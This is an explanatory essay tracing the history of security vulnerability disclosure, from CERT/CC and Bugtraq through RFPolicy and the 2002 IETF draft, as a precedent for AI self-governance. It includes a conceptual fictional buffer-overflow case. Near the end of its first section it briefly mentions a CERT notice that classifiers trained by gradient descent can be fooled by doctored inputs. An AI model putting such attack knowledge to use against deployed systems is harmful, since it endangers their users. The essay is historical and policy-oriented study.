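# Vulnerability disclosure in computer security as a precedent for AI self-governance

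## What a software vulnerability is, and why publishing one is a dilemma

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling other people about a security flaw in software or hardware. Whoever finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. The decision is hard because the same facts help both the people who defend computers and the people who break into them. Over about thirty-five years, the computer security field has developed shared rules for disclosure, although its members need no licence to practise and no body is in charge. Since 2018, AI researchers and companies, who also produce knowledge and tools that others can misuse, have borrowed some of those rules.

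A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a product do what its owner does not want. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A program that prints the wrong date is a nuisance, but an attacker gains nothing from it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, formally defines a vulnerability in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The policy is usually implicit, since few firms write down that strangers may not run commands on their servers, so the line between a vulnerability and other bugs is not always clear. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, describe the centre's working test as what a reasonable user or administrator would accept, and concede that one person's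 feature may be another's vulnerability.

### One bug, from discovery to the last update

Suppose a company sells Tallybox, a fictional program that ten thousand small firms run on their own servers to track orders. The company is the vendor, a term that also covers the unpaid volunteers who maintain open-source software. Two years ago, one of the company's programmers wrote the login page and set aside room in memory for a user name of 64 characters, but forgot to check the length of what a visitor types. Every copy has had the mistake since then, but nobody can exploit it because nobody knows about it.

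**Day 1.** Mara, a software tester, types 300 characters into the name field and the server crashes. The extra characters have overwritten neighbouring memory, where the computer keeps track of which instruction to run next. By evening she knows which characters to send to make the server run a command of her choosing, with no password. This is a buffer overflow. Arbaugh and colleagues describe a real one in 1997 mail-server software, which was also triggered by an overlong user name. Mara is now the finder. Her code is an exploit, meaning code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability. Because she wrote it only to show that the flaw is real, it is also a proof of concept.

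She cannot tell whether she is the first to find the flaw. If she is, nobody is in danger yet. If a criminal group found it last winter, that group profits from each day that nobody else finds it. The security writer Bruce Schneier described this stage in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, as either an enormous risk or no risk at all, depending on who knows about the flaw (2000).

**Day 2.** Mara writes to the vendor and attaches her proof of concept. At this point the vendor benefits most from knowing, because almost nobody else can repair Tallybox at the source. If the company had ignored her, she could have gone to a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC that passes reports between finders and vendors and settles disputes. But the company answers on Day 4, reproduces the crash, and agrees with her on an embargo, which means both will keep quiet until a repair is ready.

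**Days 4 to 50.** Adding the missing length check takes an afternoon, but looking for the same mistake elsewhere in the program and testing the repair on every version that customers still run takes weeks. Nobody tells the server administrators at the ten thousand firms during this time, though knowing would help them a good deal, since some of them could take the login page off the internet. The embargo is meant to keep more attackers from learning about the flaw, but it does nothing to stop those who already know.

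**Day 50.** The vendor releases a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, with an advisory explaining how to install it. Mara publishes her own account the same day, and the flaw receives a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Administrators can now protect themselves, but attackers who didn't know about the flaw also learn of it, either from the advisory or by comparing the new version of the program with the old one. This begins the patch gap, the time between the release of a patch and its installation by users.

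**On day 57**, somebody packages the attack as a script that anyone can run. Arbaugh and colleagues regard scripting as the point at which a vulnerability begins to be exploited on a large scale. Their clearest case is phf, a small directory program that came with two popular web servers. Its finder posted the details publicly in February 1996, and instructions for fixing it followed within weeks. A script appeared in June. Most of the break-ins that victims reported to CERT/CC came after the script, but the rate climbed steeply only in August, and reports kept coming until November 1998. Many victims never report break-ins, so these reports are better evidence of when the break-ins happened than of how many there were.

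**Day 93.** A typical firm has now finished updating, if Tallybox's customers resemble the organisations in Verizon's yearly breach report. The median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Even when a flaw was on the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to use, organisations had fully patched it in only 26% of cases.

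**Day 900.** The last vulnerable copy of Tallybox disappears when its owner throws out the computer. Nobody ever patched it.

In all three cases that Arbaugh and colleagues studied in 2000, the patch came first, then publicity, then a script for exploiting the flaw. CERT/CC would have preferred that nobody ever write a script and that the flaw die out quickly, but this was rare. Attacks now often come before the patch. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at −7 days, meaning that exploitation starts, on average, a week before the patch exists. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

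A mean like that can combine two very different groups, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) separated in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*. Of 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, they found a dated patch for only 15.7%. After excluding the days on which a catalogue had listed flaws in bulk, they could tell whether the patch or the evidence of exploitation came first for 366. The patch came first for 307 of these. For the other 59, the evidence of exploitation came first, and the patch followed after a median of 7.6 days. Both kinds of date can lag the real event, sometimes by years, because most of the exploitation dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw. They found no public date for when the vendor first heard of the problem (Day 2 in Mara's case) for any of the 3,758, which makes it hard to say how quickly vendors respond to a private report.

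### Three choices

Schneier called the period from when a flaw first exists until the last patch is installed the "window of exposure". The aim is to keep the total risk over that period small. Letting fewer people know about the flaw lowers the risk at any given time, and releasing and installing the patch sooner shortens the period. These two approaches conflict because secrecy tends to remove the pressure on the vendor to hurry, while publicity informs attackers.

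Mara could have said nothing. The main reason for silence is the hope that attackers will never find the flaw if nobody points it out. Some finders choose this, and some vendors prefer it because it spares them bad press. It is nearly impossible to know how well silence works because, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out, its outcomes are hidden by definition. Still, the idea is not foolish, and *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* used data to examine the more basic question of whether looking for vulnerabilities is worth the effort.

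Full disclosure means publishing everything known about a vulnerability at once, whether or not a patch exists. Its main justification is that it puts pressure on the vendor, who can ignore a private letter more easily than customers who have read the details. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a short taxonomy from the disclose.io project, calls the method "a forcing function, but a blunt one". Full disclosure also lets administrators defend themselves in the meantime and lets other researchers check the claim, which they could not do from a vague warning. However, attackers may learn how the attack works before anybody has a defence against it.

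In coordinated disclosure, the course Mara took, the finder tells the vendor about a flaw privately and publishes it later, by agreement or at a deadline. Reporting privately first gives the vendor time to write a patch, and publishing later lets users know what they were exposed to. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes both steps as widely accepted best practice. If the report stayed private, the vendor would be free to do nothing, which is why there is a disclosure deadline, a number of days after which the finder publishes regardless. People used to call this responsible disclosure. CERT/CC and others dropped the name because vendors and finders disagreed about what was responsible. Vendors thought it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders thought it irresponsible to leave a flaw unpatched.

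Some arithmetic on Tallybox shows what the disagreement depends on. We can measure the danger in attacker-days, the number of groups able to use the flaw multiplied by the number of days they have to use it. Suppose forty groups would attack Tallybox if they knew how, and *k* of them already know.

- Under coordinated disclosure, *k* groups have about 50 days before the patch, which makes 50*k* attacker-days.
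- Under full disclosure on Day 1, suppose the alarmed vendor manages a patch in ten days. All forty groups have those ten days, which makes 400.

The two courses do equal harm when *k* is 8. If publication also leads half the firms to take their login pages offline, its harm halves to 200 and the two are equal when *k* is 4. After the patch the courses look alike, with forty groups hunting for servers that nobody has updated. Silence avoids that stage, so it does less harm than either alternative if *k* is zero and stays zero. If *k* is 1 or more, the harm from silence keeps growing until the last copy of Tallybox is out of use.

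A great deal therefore depends on how likely someone else is to find the same vulnerability independently, which is called rediscovery, and on how much faster a vendor works under public scrutiny, and Mara knows neither. The same uncertainty is a reason to avoid long embargoes. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners, warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw themselves and a secret shared among many parties tends to leak.

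An older study offers evidence against both staying silent and publishing. Bilge and Dumitraş, whose results Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. Those attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, and once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as a hundred thousandfold. The sample contains only flaws that attackers had already found, so a finder like Mara cannot use it to estimate how likely it is that hers is one of them.

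### Rules without a regulator

Self-governance here means that practitioners make the rules and uphold them among themselves, without a licence or a central authority. A doctor who breaks the rules of medicine can lose the right to practise, but Mara needed nobody's permission to start looking for flaws, and no board can strike her off. The texts that guide her are advisory. CERT/CC states that its guide is not a standard and that the centre has no authority to declare its advice the proper way of doing things. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*, written for people who report flaws in open-source projects, calls itself "a set of guidelines".

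People follow such rules mostly because each side has something the other wants. The finder can publish at any time, which gives the vendor a reason to cooperate. The vendor can offer public credit, a bug bounty (a payment for the report) or a safe harbour (a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith). CERT/CC advises favouring rewards for good behaviour over punishment for bad, which is sensible for people who have little power to punish.

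No central authority controlled the window of exposure, and Schneier thought in 2000 that imposing rules on such a chaotic system did not work. Finders and vendors later wrote rules anyway.

Governments are also involved in disclosure. CISA notes that US federal civilian agencies must publish a disclosure policy and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to have one. Both measures oblige organisations to provide somewhere to send a report, but Mara still decides whether to send one. In 2026 the US government also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that people find with AI, but the law-firm briefing *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that it does not replace the existing disclosure programs.

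### Why AI researchers look to this field

Partnership on AI, a body that brings together AI companies and outside experts, looked for fields that had already faced the question of whether to publish dangerous research, and chose computer security, synthetic biology and nuclear engineering. The wartime project that built the atomic bomb confined its secrets to a small number of vetted people on guarded sites. Biologists grade their laboratories by the danger of the materials they handle. Both methods depend on controlling places and materials, so they do little to stop a capable outsider who needs only a laptop.

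Machine learning looks more like computer security on this point. In both fields, companies do much of the work, and anyone with skill and a computer can take part. The second similarity holds better for people who test, adapt or misuse models than for people who build the largest ones, because training those takes whole data centres.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the question of whether computer security's norm of responsible disclosure would extend to AI, and if so, whom a finder should notify and how long before publication. A year later, OpenAI held back its text-generating model GPT-2 and released it in stages, which it described as an experiment in responsible disclosure. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) observed that OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security to argue for prompt and full publication.

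The first question about this history is whether the rules worked, that is, whether vendors repaired flaws sooner and attackers did less damage than they would have otherwise. The second is whether the conditions that made the rules work exist in AI. Mara could report the flaw to a company, the company could write a patch, and its customers could install it. Partnership on AI sees the main difficulty in meeting these conditions. If someone invents a way to make convincing fake video, the weakness is in human eyesight, which no vendor maintains. CERT/CC ran into the same problem with a flaw in software. It issued a notice that an attacker can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, a standard method in machine learning, by feeding it doctored inputs. Then it had to work out whom to tell. The inventors of the method had not put it into anyone's product, and there was no practical way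 to find out who had.

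## 1988 to 2000: from private lists to publishing everything

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet and overloaded many of them. It spread partly by exploiting a buffer overflow, the same kind of mistake as the one in Tallybox. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then had Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set up CERT/CC, a centre to keep experts in touch during emergencies and help prevent another worm.

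### How CERT/CC handled a report

Richard Pethia, who managed the centre, described its practice to a US Senate subcommittee in 1996. A finder reported a flaw privately and CERT/CC took it to the vendor. Unless there was a major threat, CERT/CC published nothing until there was a repair or workaround with directions for installing it. It then sent an advisory directly to more than 100,000 sites. Pethia mentioned no time limit for the vendor.

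He was cautious because he believed intruders were better organised than the people they attacked. They had their own publications and conferences and passed new methods around quickly, while system administrators were often overworked and struggled to keep up with security news, let alone write their own patches. If that was right, intruders would be the first to benefit from an early announcement.

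Pethia's figures also give a rough idea of how much stayed private. CERT/CC received an average of 35 reports of new vulnerabilities per quarter in 1995, or about 140 over the year. He lists 18 advisories for that year, and a few of those warn about attacks in general. Some reports may have been mistaken or duplicates, and one advisory could cover several flaws, so the difference is not a count of real flaws that CERT/CC kept quiet. Still, a finder who reported a flaw had little reason to expect an advisory soon.

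Finders complained about this at length. Karl Strickland belonged to 8LGM, a British group that looked for flaws in Unix, the family of operating systems that ran most internet servers. He wrote in December 1994 that many people regarded CERT/CC as a "one-way channel" that took information in and never gave any out. As an example, he said that people had known of a problem in lpd, the Unix printing program, since about 1986 and that CERT/CC had found it too sensitive to deal with. This was at least partly unfair, since Pethia's list includes a 1991 advisory on lpd in Sun's version of Unix, though possibly for a different flaw. Strickland had a better complaint from his own experience. He had added the fix for a remote-login flaw to FreeBSD, a free version of Unix, but CERT/CC refused to give him information about the flaw when he asked.

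Even published advisories could be too vague to help readers test their systems. In *Old vulnerability disclosure please?*, Michael Neuman (1994) wrote from Los Alamos National Laboratory to ask for details of six old flaws, the earliest from 1990, so that he could test whether newer systems had the same bugs. Bob Manson objected to telling only some people, because somebody then had to decide who was important enough to know. Bill Nickless of Argonne National Laboratory agreed with him.

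### Bugtraq

Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list on 5 November 1993 as an alternative. Anyone could join and post, and at first nobody moderated the list. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* describes the first message in the archive, in which Peter Shipley showed how to exploit a flaw in xterm, a program for typing commands in a window. CERT/CC had just issued an advisory about the flaw, and Shipley used the advisory's number as his subject line. Brian Bartholomew, a University of Florida mathematician who posted as bb, thanked him for leaving out the "legal noise". Bartholomew hoped people would write later posts so they could go straight into an automated testing system, which is a defensive use of an exploit.

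In *FROM THE MODERATOR*, Chasin (1994) reminded the list's 2,000 members that they were there to explain flaws in Unix thoroughly, including how to exploit and repair them. He added that the list was not about breaking into systems, but he had no way of knowing what members did with what they read.

Chasin had some control over Bugtraq, and he banned passwords, credit card numbers and stolen source code from it. In May 1995, when the list had 2,500 subscribers, he removed 43 of them in two days for violating its purpose, and in June he began approving messages before they went out. The field had little enforcement beyond this, and anyone he removed could still publish elsewhere. By February 2000 the list had more than 40,000 subscribers.

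Bugtraq was a problem for vendors because their customers learned of flaws at the same time as everyone else, and vendors could no longer decide alone when a flaw became urgent.

### SCO in November 1994

The Santa Cruz Operation, or SCO, sold a version of Unix for personal computers. 8LGM told the company about four flaws, any of which let a user with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. By Strickland's account, SCO engineer Bela Lubkin replied that the company would fix the problems only in its next release, and that nobody could make the login program secure in the older ones. On 25 November Lubkin wrote that delivering patches within six weeks would be "a heroic act" for the support staff. 8LGM posted its advisories a few days later, and SCO released the patches about two days after that.

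Lubkin told the list his side on 30 November, speaking for himself and not for SCO. "We were slacking; we'd had more than enough time to produce fixes," he wrote. SCO's programmers had already corrected the code for future versions, but hadn't produced a patch that existing customers could install. They started on one in earnest only when 8LGM said it would publish. Lubkin had been asking the company for security fixes for some time, and he admitted that 8LGM made it impossible for management to ignore the problem. He resented that the group then refused to wait for the patches. Strickland answered that 8LGM had offered another week if SCO could give a reason, and that nobody had replied.

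In *Full Disclosure works, here's proof*, Christopher Klaus (1994) reposted SCO's announcement of the patches as evidence for full disclosure. Lubkin's admission makes this an unusually good case, because vendors rarely admit to a delay and he had no obvious reason to invent one. But it is weaker evidence for full disclosure, because 8LGM had said in its advisory on one of the four flaws that it would withhold the exploit details until there was a patch. Dave Brookshire asked why the group had changed its habits. SCO had also started work before 8LGM published anything, when it had only been warned that publication was coming, which is closer to how a disclosure deadline works. When a reader asked where the full disclosure had taken place, Klaus replied that he meant telling the world instead of a few organisations, and that this didn't require a ready-made exploit script.

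Because of this speed, SCO released patches that it called preliminary and warned it had not fully tested. CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Advisory VB-94:01.sco* (1994) passed SCO's announcement on to a wider audience, following the centre's rule of waiting for a repair before publishing.

### The argument for publishing everything

Advocates of full disclosure argued that attackers probably know about the flaw already, that defenders need the details, and that vendors act only under pressure. People on Bugtraq debated all three claims in the days around SCO's patches.

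Alan Hannan argued that it was silly to think a cracker "with half a brain" couldn't work out the exploit. In a passage that Pat Myrto quoted in reply, he added that withheld details still circulated, but only among people who would misuse them. Pethia's description of a well-connected underground gives this some support.

But even if some attackers know about a flaw, others may not. In the Tallybox arithmetic, Hannan was claiming that *k*, the number of groups that already have the exploit, is close to the number that would use it. Pethia told the Senate that easy-to-use tools were letting people with little skill carry out attacks they could never have devised. Lubkin made a related objection when 8LGM took apart one of SCO's new patches and announced it would publish the exploit within days. He asked the group to give administrators in far-off places time to hear about the patch, and pointed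 out that other vendors might have the same flaw and no patch yet.

Klaus himself contradicted the premise that publishing a flaw tells attackers nothing new, while arguing for something else. He said he would hurry to install a patch for a published flaw, since every "wannabe" hacker would soon be trying it on his system, but not a patch for a flaw that only SCO and CERT/CC knew about. So he expected publication to bring new attackers, though a person could accept that and still think publishing is worth it.

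The second premise, that defenders need details, rested on distrust of patches. Strickland argued that if you don't know what the hole is, you can't be sure anyone has fixed it, and reminded readers of some mail-program patches from Sun that had made people wary. He also thought secrecy after a patch was pointless, because a hacker with time and skill could work out the flaw from the patch, as 8LGM had just done with one of SCO's. A busy administrator could not, so publishing the details gave the administrator the same information.

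Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, doubted that most administrators could use the details. He taught tutorials for people who ran major computer centres and were moving them to Unix. They knew neither Unix nor the C programming language, and their lawyers and insurers wouldn't let them use free software. Many weren't on the internet. Even experts with the source code, including professionals at Sun, had tried and failed to fix a well-known flaw in the Unix mail program. Spafford wondered how much of the demand for details came from users of free Unix systems who wanted to protect themselves at other people's expense.

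This objection limits the second premise but doesn't refute it. Details help the minority who can act on them, and some of that minority maintain systems that many people use or write tools that the rest depend on. The administrators Spafford described still gained nothing from an exploit and had to defend against anyone else who had read it.

Most of the quarrel was about whether public disclosure put useful pressure on vendors. Spafford wrote on 28 November that he had never seen evidence that full disclosure produced good patches faster. From what people at computer companies told him, it sometimes made them release repairs with less testing, and some of those repairs didn't completely work. Two days later SCO released its partly tested patches, and both sides could reasonably cite the release as support. Spafford then guessed that SCO would have taken just as long if 8LGM had reported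 privately. Klaus replied that Lubkin had already said otherwise, and that in his own experience the first thing a company asked about a security problem was how many people knew about it.

Klaus had the stronger argument about SCO, but both he and Spafford admitted that they had only anecdotes about vendors in general. Spafford wanted testable data before anyone claimed that one policy produced patches faster than another. Klaus suggested, with a grin, that CERT/CC publish a graph of how long each company had taken to fix the flaws reported to it and whether each flaw had become public, which would have been a good start on gathering that data.

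The two camps also disagreed less than they seemed to. Paul Walmsley read through about twenty posts and had trouble finding significant differences between the positions of Spafford and Myrto, one of Spafford's angriest critics. Spafford had said in a later message that he favoured full disclosure after a certain point. Much of the disagreement was over when to publish and whether the vendor should have a say.

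### Hackers become experts

Lubkin also questioned who 8LGM were. He wrote that CERT/CC was "a recognized and official carrier" for information about flaws, whereas 8LGM looked like former "black hats" (hackers who break in for their own ends) trying to pass as "white hats" (who do it to improve security). Strickland invited anyone with evidence against the group to send it to Bugtraq and to Scotland Yard. Although Lubkin was an SCO engineer, the company had relied on 8LGM's technical work and credited the group by name in its announcement.

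Many finders were in this position in 1994, and by the early 2000s companies were competing to hire them. Goerzen and Coleman trace the change in *Wearing Many Hats*, using dozens of interviews and archives from the period. In their account, Bugtraq mattered because people from NASA, universities and the hacker underground argued there on equal terms. Hackers who posted flaws with clear explanations came to be seen as "security researchers", first by other subscribers and later by employers. Some then dropped their pseudonyms because they wanted credit under their own names. Adam Shostack, who was present for much of this, judged Goerzen and Coleman's history a good one on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

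This kind of authority was possible because an exploit is easy to check. A reader with the right machine could run Shipley's commands and see whether they worked, whether or not he had a degree. Few fields let people test a stranger's claim so easily, and this largely explains how computer security managed without licences. But a working exploit proves only that its author can find flaws, not that they will choose a sensible time to publish, and Lubkin had reason to treat the two separately.

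Besides skill, Goerzen and Coleman give a good deal of credit to publicity, and Microsoft was the favourite target. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that copied the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT machine. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw, because the user first needed administrator access. L0pht, a hacker group in Boston, was meanwhile developing L0phtCrack, a program for recovering Windows passwords. The group's slogan, "make the theoretical practical", was aimed at vendors who dismissed reported flaws as theoretical. In 1998 another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, which let a person with little skill control somebody else's Windows machine. Tools like these embarrassed Microsoft, but criminals could also use them as they were.

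Microsoft's tone had already begun to change. In July 1997 its staff met three of their harshest critics over dinner in Las Vegas. Its marketing director for Windows NT told a trade newspaper that hackers "do a service". One of the three critics, L0pht's Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, thought the company had sent its people against their will, and he nearly walked out. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company later hired hackers to work on it.

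Goerzen and Coleman, in *Hacking Security*, write that the dotcom boom and official fears of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" helped hackers become security professionals. They also describe hackers who rejected the new profession. Members of a movement called anti-security believed that only the underground should know about exploits, and some broke into white hats' machines to make their point. *The regimes of ethical hacking* (2025) argues that the change came from a long interaction in which hackers and companies adapted to each other, and not simply from companies buying hackers off.

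### L0pht at the Senate

On 19 May 1998, seven members of L0pht testified before the US Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. The hearing was one of the first in Congress specifically about cybersecurity, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The hearing record, *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998), lists the seven as Mudge, Weld Pond, Kingpin, John Tan, Space Rogue, Brian Oblivion and Stefan Von Neumann, nearly all handles. The chairman, Fred Thompson, introduced L0pht as a "hacker think tank" that looked for weaknesses to persuade companies to design more secure systems.

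In their written statement, L0pht's members described security on the internet as almost nonexistent. They also said they could make the internet unusable for the entire nation in less than 30 minutes, the claim that made the hearing famous. Senator Joseph Lieberman called this extraordinarily unsettling. According to CBS News, some security experts told reporters that L0pht's claims might be hyperbole.

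Nobody at the hearing could check the claim the way a Bugtraq reader could check an exploit, and L0pht could hardly demonstrate it. The senators had to rely on the group's reputation, which it had built over several years by publishing flaws that turned out to be real. Neumann's testimony also helped, because he was a scientist with conventional credentials and told them much the same about the state of the country's computers.

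In 2000 L0pht merged with @stake, a new security firm. That summer Marcus Ranum, who ran a security company, argued in a keynote at the Black Hat conference that full disclosure armed unskilled attackers. Scott Culp of Microsoft took up the argument the following year. In *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, Weld Pond conceded that ending the practice would mean fewer vandalised websites. But he thought it would do more harm than good, because attackers who could find or buy flaws would then have many months to use each one undisturbed.

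Weld Pond also had an informal comparison of the kind Spafford had asked for. Researchers who never meant to publish told him that vendors treated them very differently from how they treated L0pht. Microsoft and Lotus had recently been fixing flaws within two weeks of his reporting them. L0pht was famous by then, so its reputation may have influenced vendors as much as the prospect of publication did. Because vendors were responding that quickly, he saw good reason to tell them first, and he said that most researchers now did.

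He was less happy with the results further along. Programmers kept making the same mistakes, such as buffer overflows, despite years of published examples. Finders could make a flaw widely known by going to the press, but most users didn't take the news as a reason to patch their own machines.

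## 2000 to 2018: writing rules with no body to enforce them

By Weld Pond's account, most finders now told the vendor first, but finders and vendors had never agreed on how long the finder should then wait before publishing. Vendors whose products' flaws had just appeared on Bugtraq would protest that they had never had a chance to respond, or that an unwritten rule entitled them to some number of days' notice. One finder, who posted to Bugtraq under the handle rain forest puppy, heard this often enough to write down a rule. *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000) announced a policy that its author would follow from then on and that anyone else could use, change or ignore.

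### Five working days and 45 days

Rain forest puppy's June 2000 disclosure policy allowed two days for first contact and five more before publication. After readers sent more than 400 suggestions, a simpler version followed in October. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000) gives a vendor five working days to answer the finder's first email, and an automatic reply does not count. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder should publish. If the vendor does answer, it has to send news at least every five working days, and the finder is supposed to allow whatever time the repair takes, within reason.

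The five days were for starting a conversation, so vendors who objected that they couldn't fix anything in a week had misread the policy. To a vendor who wanted more time, rain forest puppy replied that "you don't have *anything* technically", because a finder was free to publish at once and any wait was a favour.

At least two disclosure policies were older than RFPolicy, which the University of Fribourg says is known as the first attempt to formalise disclosure. Russ Cooper ran NTBugtraq, a mailing list for flaws in Windows. From July 1999 he gave vendors 48 hours to confirm a report and at most 14 days to supply a fix, according to *Software Vulnerabilities* (Cencini, Yu and Chan, 2005). He also reproduced each flaw before contacting the vendor. The other policy, listed in Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, also dates from 1999. It came from a hacker group, the Nomad Mobile Research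 Center, and gave vendors a month's notice of the most serious problems.

CERT/CC made the bigger change. In 1996 its manager had described a practice that set no time limit for the vendor, but from 9 October 2000 it would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC 2000). It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the fix required changing an internet standard or the core of an operating system. It still refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, they helped far fewer people than malicious users harmed with them.

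CERT/CC had seen finders publish flaws on their own, often with working exploits, when they thought nothing else would make a vendor act. A fixed disclosure date gave finders a reason to report privately instead. Shawn Hernan, who led CERT/CC's vulnerability team, said in ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) that the industry "is moving away from polar extremes".

### Culp and "information anarchy"

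Over the following year five worms, called Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda, spread through computers around the world. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, put part of the blame on finders in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He pointed out that step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws behind all five worms were widely available. The worms used the same techniques as the instructions, and in some cases the same file names and code.

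He then responded to the usual arguments for publishing exploits. He argued that administrators don't need to understand a flaw to install a patch, just as people take aspirin without studying headaches. He also said that exploits had not frightened users into patching, since vendors had released patches for these flaws as much as a year before the worms and few people had installed them. On the pressure that exploits put on vendors, he warned that if talking openly about flaws always led to attacks, vendors would find other ways to protect their customers. He asked finders to keep publishing what a flaw affected and how to fix it, but to leave out instructions for exploiting it.

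The copied code is good evidence that the worm writers saved themselves work. It doesn't show how many worms there would have been without code to copy, and Culp conceded that clever people would go on writing them. His point about old patches also makes the remedy harder. If an attack can come a year after the patch, finders would have to withhold their exploits for at least a year to prevent it, but Culp's allies soon proposed withholding them for only a month.

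On 8 November 2001, Microsoft and five security firms announced that they would leave exploit details out of their first advisories and wait 30 days before publishing more. Poulsen (2001), in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*, named the plan's chief architect as Chris Wysopal of @stake, who until recently had used the handle Weld Pond. Christopher Klaus, the founder of Internet Security Systems, also backed the plan, though in 1994 he had cited SCO's patches as proof that full disclosure works.

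Elias Levy, a former moderator of Bugtraq, called the group "an information cartel". During the 30 days, its members could share the details with police, bodies that protect infrastructure, and anyone under an enforceable promise of secrecy, which would include their paying clients and each other. Levy had read the terms correctly, though he had a commercial interest as chief technology officer of the company behind Bugtraq.

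Marc Maiffret's firm, eEye Digital Security, had found some of the most serious flaws in Microsoft's web server. He told Poulsen that eEye already waited for patches, so he and Culp hardly differed on timing, but he would not agree to leave out the technical details. He also expected the group to call anyone who declined its terms irresponsible, which he thought would drive finders underground.

### The draft of February 2002

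The coalition wanted an official standard, which its members planned to use to pressure finders who wouldn't follow it. Wysopal wrote a draft with Steve Christey of MITRE, the non-profit organisation that created the CVE list. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) followed the IETF's convention of using MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation and MAY for an option.

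Under their draft, a vendor MUST confirm receipt of a report within 7 days and SHOULD try to resolve the problem within 30. A vendor who can't do so MUST give specific reasons, and the finder SHOULD allow more time if the vendor is acting in good faith. When the patch is ready, the vendor MAY ask for a grace period of up to 30 days, during which the finder holds back details that would help people write exploits.

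More than a dozen of the MUSTs apply to vendors, one to coordinators, one to customers and none to finders. Wysopal had told Poulsen that he wanted standards as strict for vendors as for researchers, and the rules he and Christey wrote were stricter for vendors. The three sets of rules compare as follows.

| | RFPolicy 2.0 (October 2000) | CERT/CC's rule (October 2000) | The draft (February 2002) |
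|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the vendor's first reply | 5 working days | No rule | 7 days |
| Progress reports from the vendor | Every 5 working days | No rule | Every 7 days, unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Time to repair the flaw | No limit while the vendor keeps in touch | 45 days, then publication | 30 days, with extensions |
| If the vendor never replies | The finder publishes | CERT/CC publishes on schedule | The finder brings in a coordinator |
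| Exploit details | The finder decides | CERT/CC never publishes them | The finder waits up to 30 days after release if the vendor asks |

The three policies would have handled Mara's report on Tallybox differently. She wrote to the vendor on Day 2 and got an answer on Day 4, and the patch came out on Day 50. Under RFPolicy, she would have waited for the patch, provided the company kept writing to her. CERT/CC would have published on Day 47, three days before the patch, unless the vendor had negotiated a delay. Under the draft, the company would have owed her an explanation by Day 32, and she could have held back her proof of concept until Day 80. A typical firm finished updating on Day 93.

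Attackers might not have waited until Day 80 either, since they could have studied the patch. Christey and Wysopal wrote that vendors MUST NOT assume that missing details will prevent an exploit. Their grace period slows attackers, but they acknowledged that it also keeps details from people who build scanners and intrusion detectors.

The draft lasted about a month at the IETF. *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water* (McWilliams, 2002) reports that Christey and Wysopal withdrew it on 18 March because members of the IETF's security group felt it was unsuitable "since it does not deal with technical protocols". The IETF sets standards for how computers communicate, and the draft was about how people should behave. Christey explained in December that he and Wysopal had looked for another organization to take the draft, possibly FIRST, an association of incident response teams,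 but had found none for human practices that was as open and visible as the IETF.

The proposed standard might have failed in a different forum too. Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian finder, complained that vendors would use it to call people like him irresponsible and draw attention away from their own "buggyware". *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* (Fisher, 2002) reported that much of the other criticism was also about the word "responsible". Ten early reviewers had sent in 600 comments, and Christey recalled that even 30 days' notice was controversial, because some finders and administrators wanted less and some vendors wanted more.

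### The Organization for Internet Safety

The companies went ahead without the IETF. In September 2002, eleven of them, including Microsoft, Oracle, Symantec and @stake, launched the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS) (Internet News, *New Industry Group to Pen Bug-Reporting Standards*, 2002). Fisher (2003) wrote in *OIS Tackles Vulnerability Reporting* that the group's plan would stay close to the withdrawn draft, and described Christey and Wysopal, who wrote that draft, as members. Wysopal's employer was a member, but Christey was not. He had already complained that people kept mistaking him for one, and he objected that OIS did not hold its discussions in the open.

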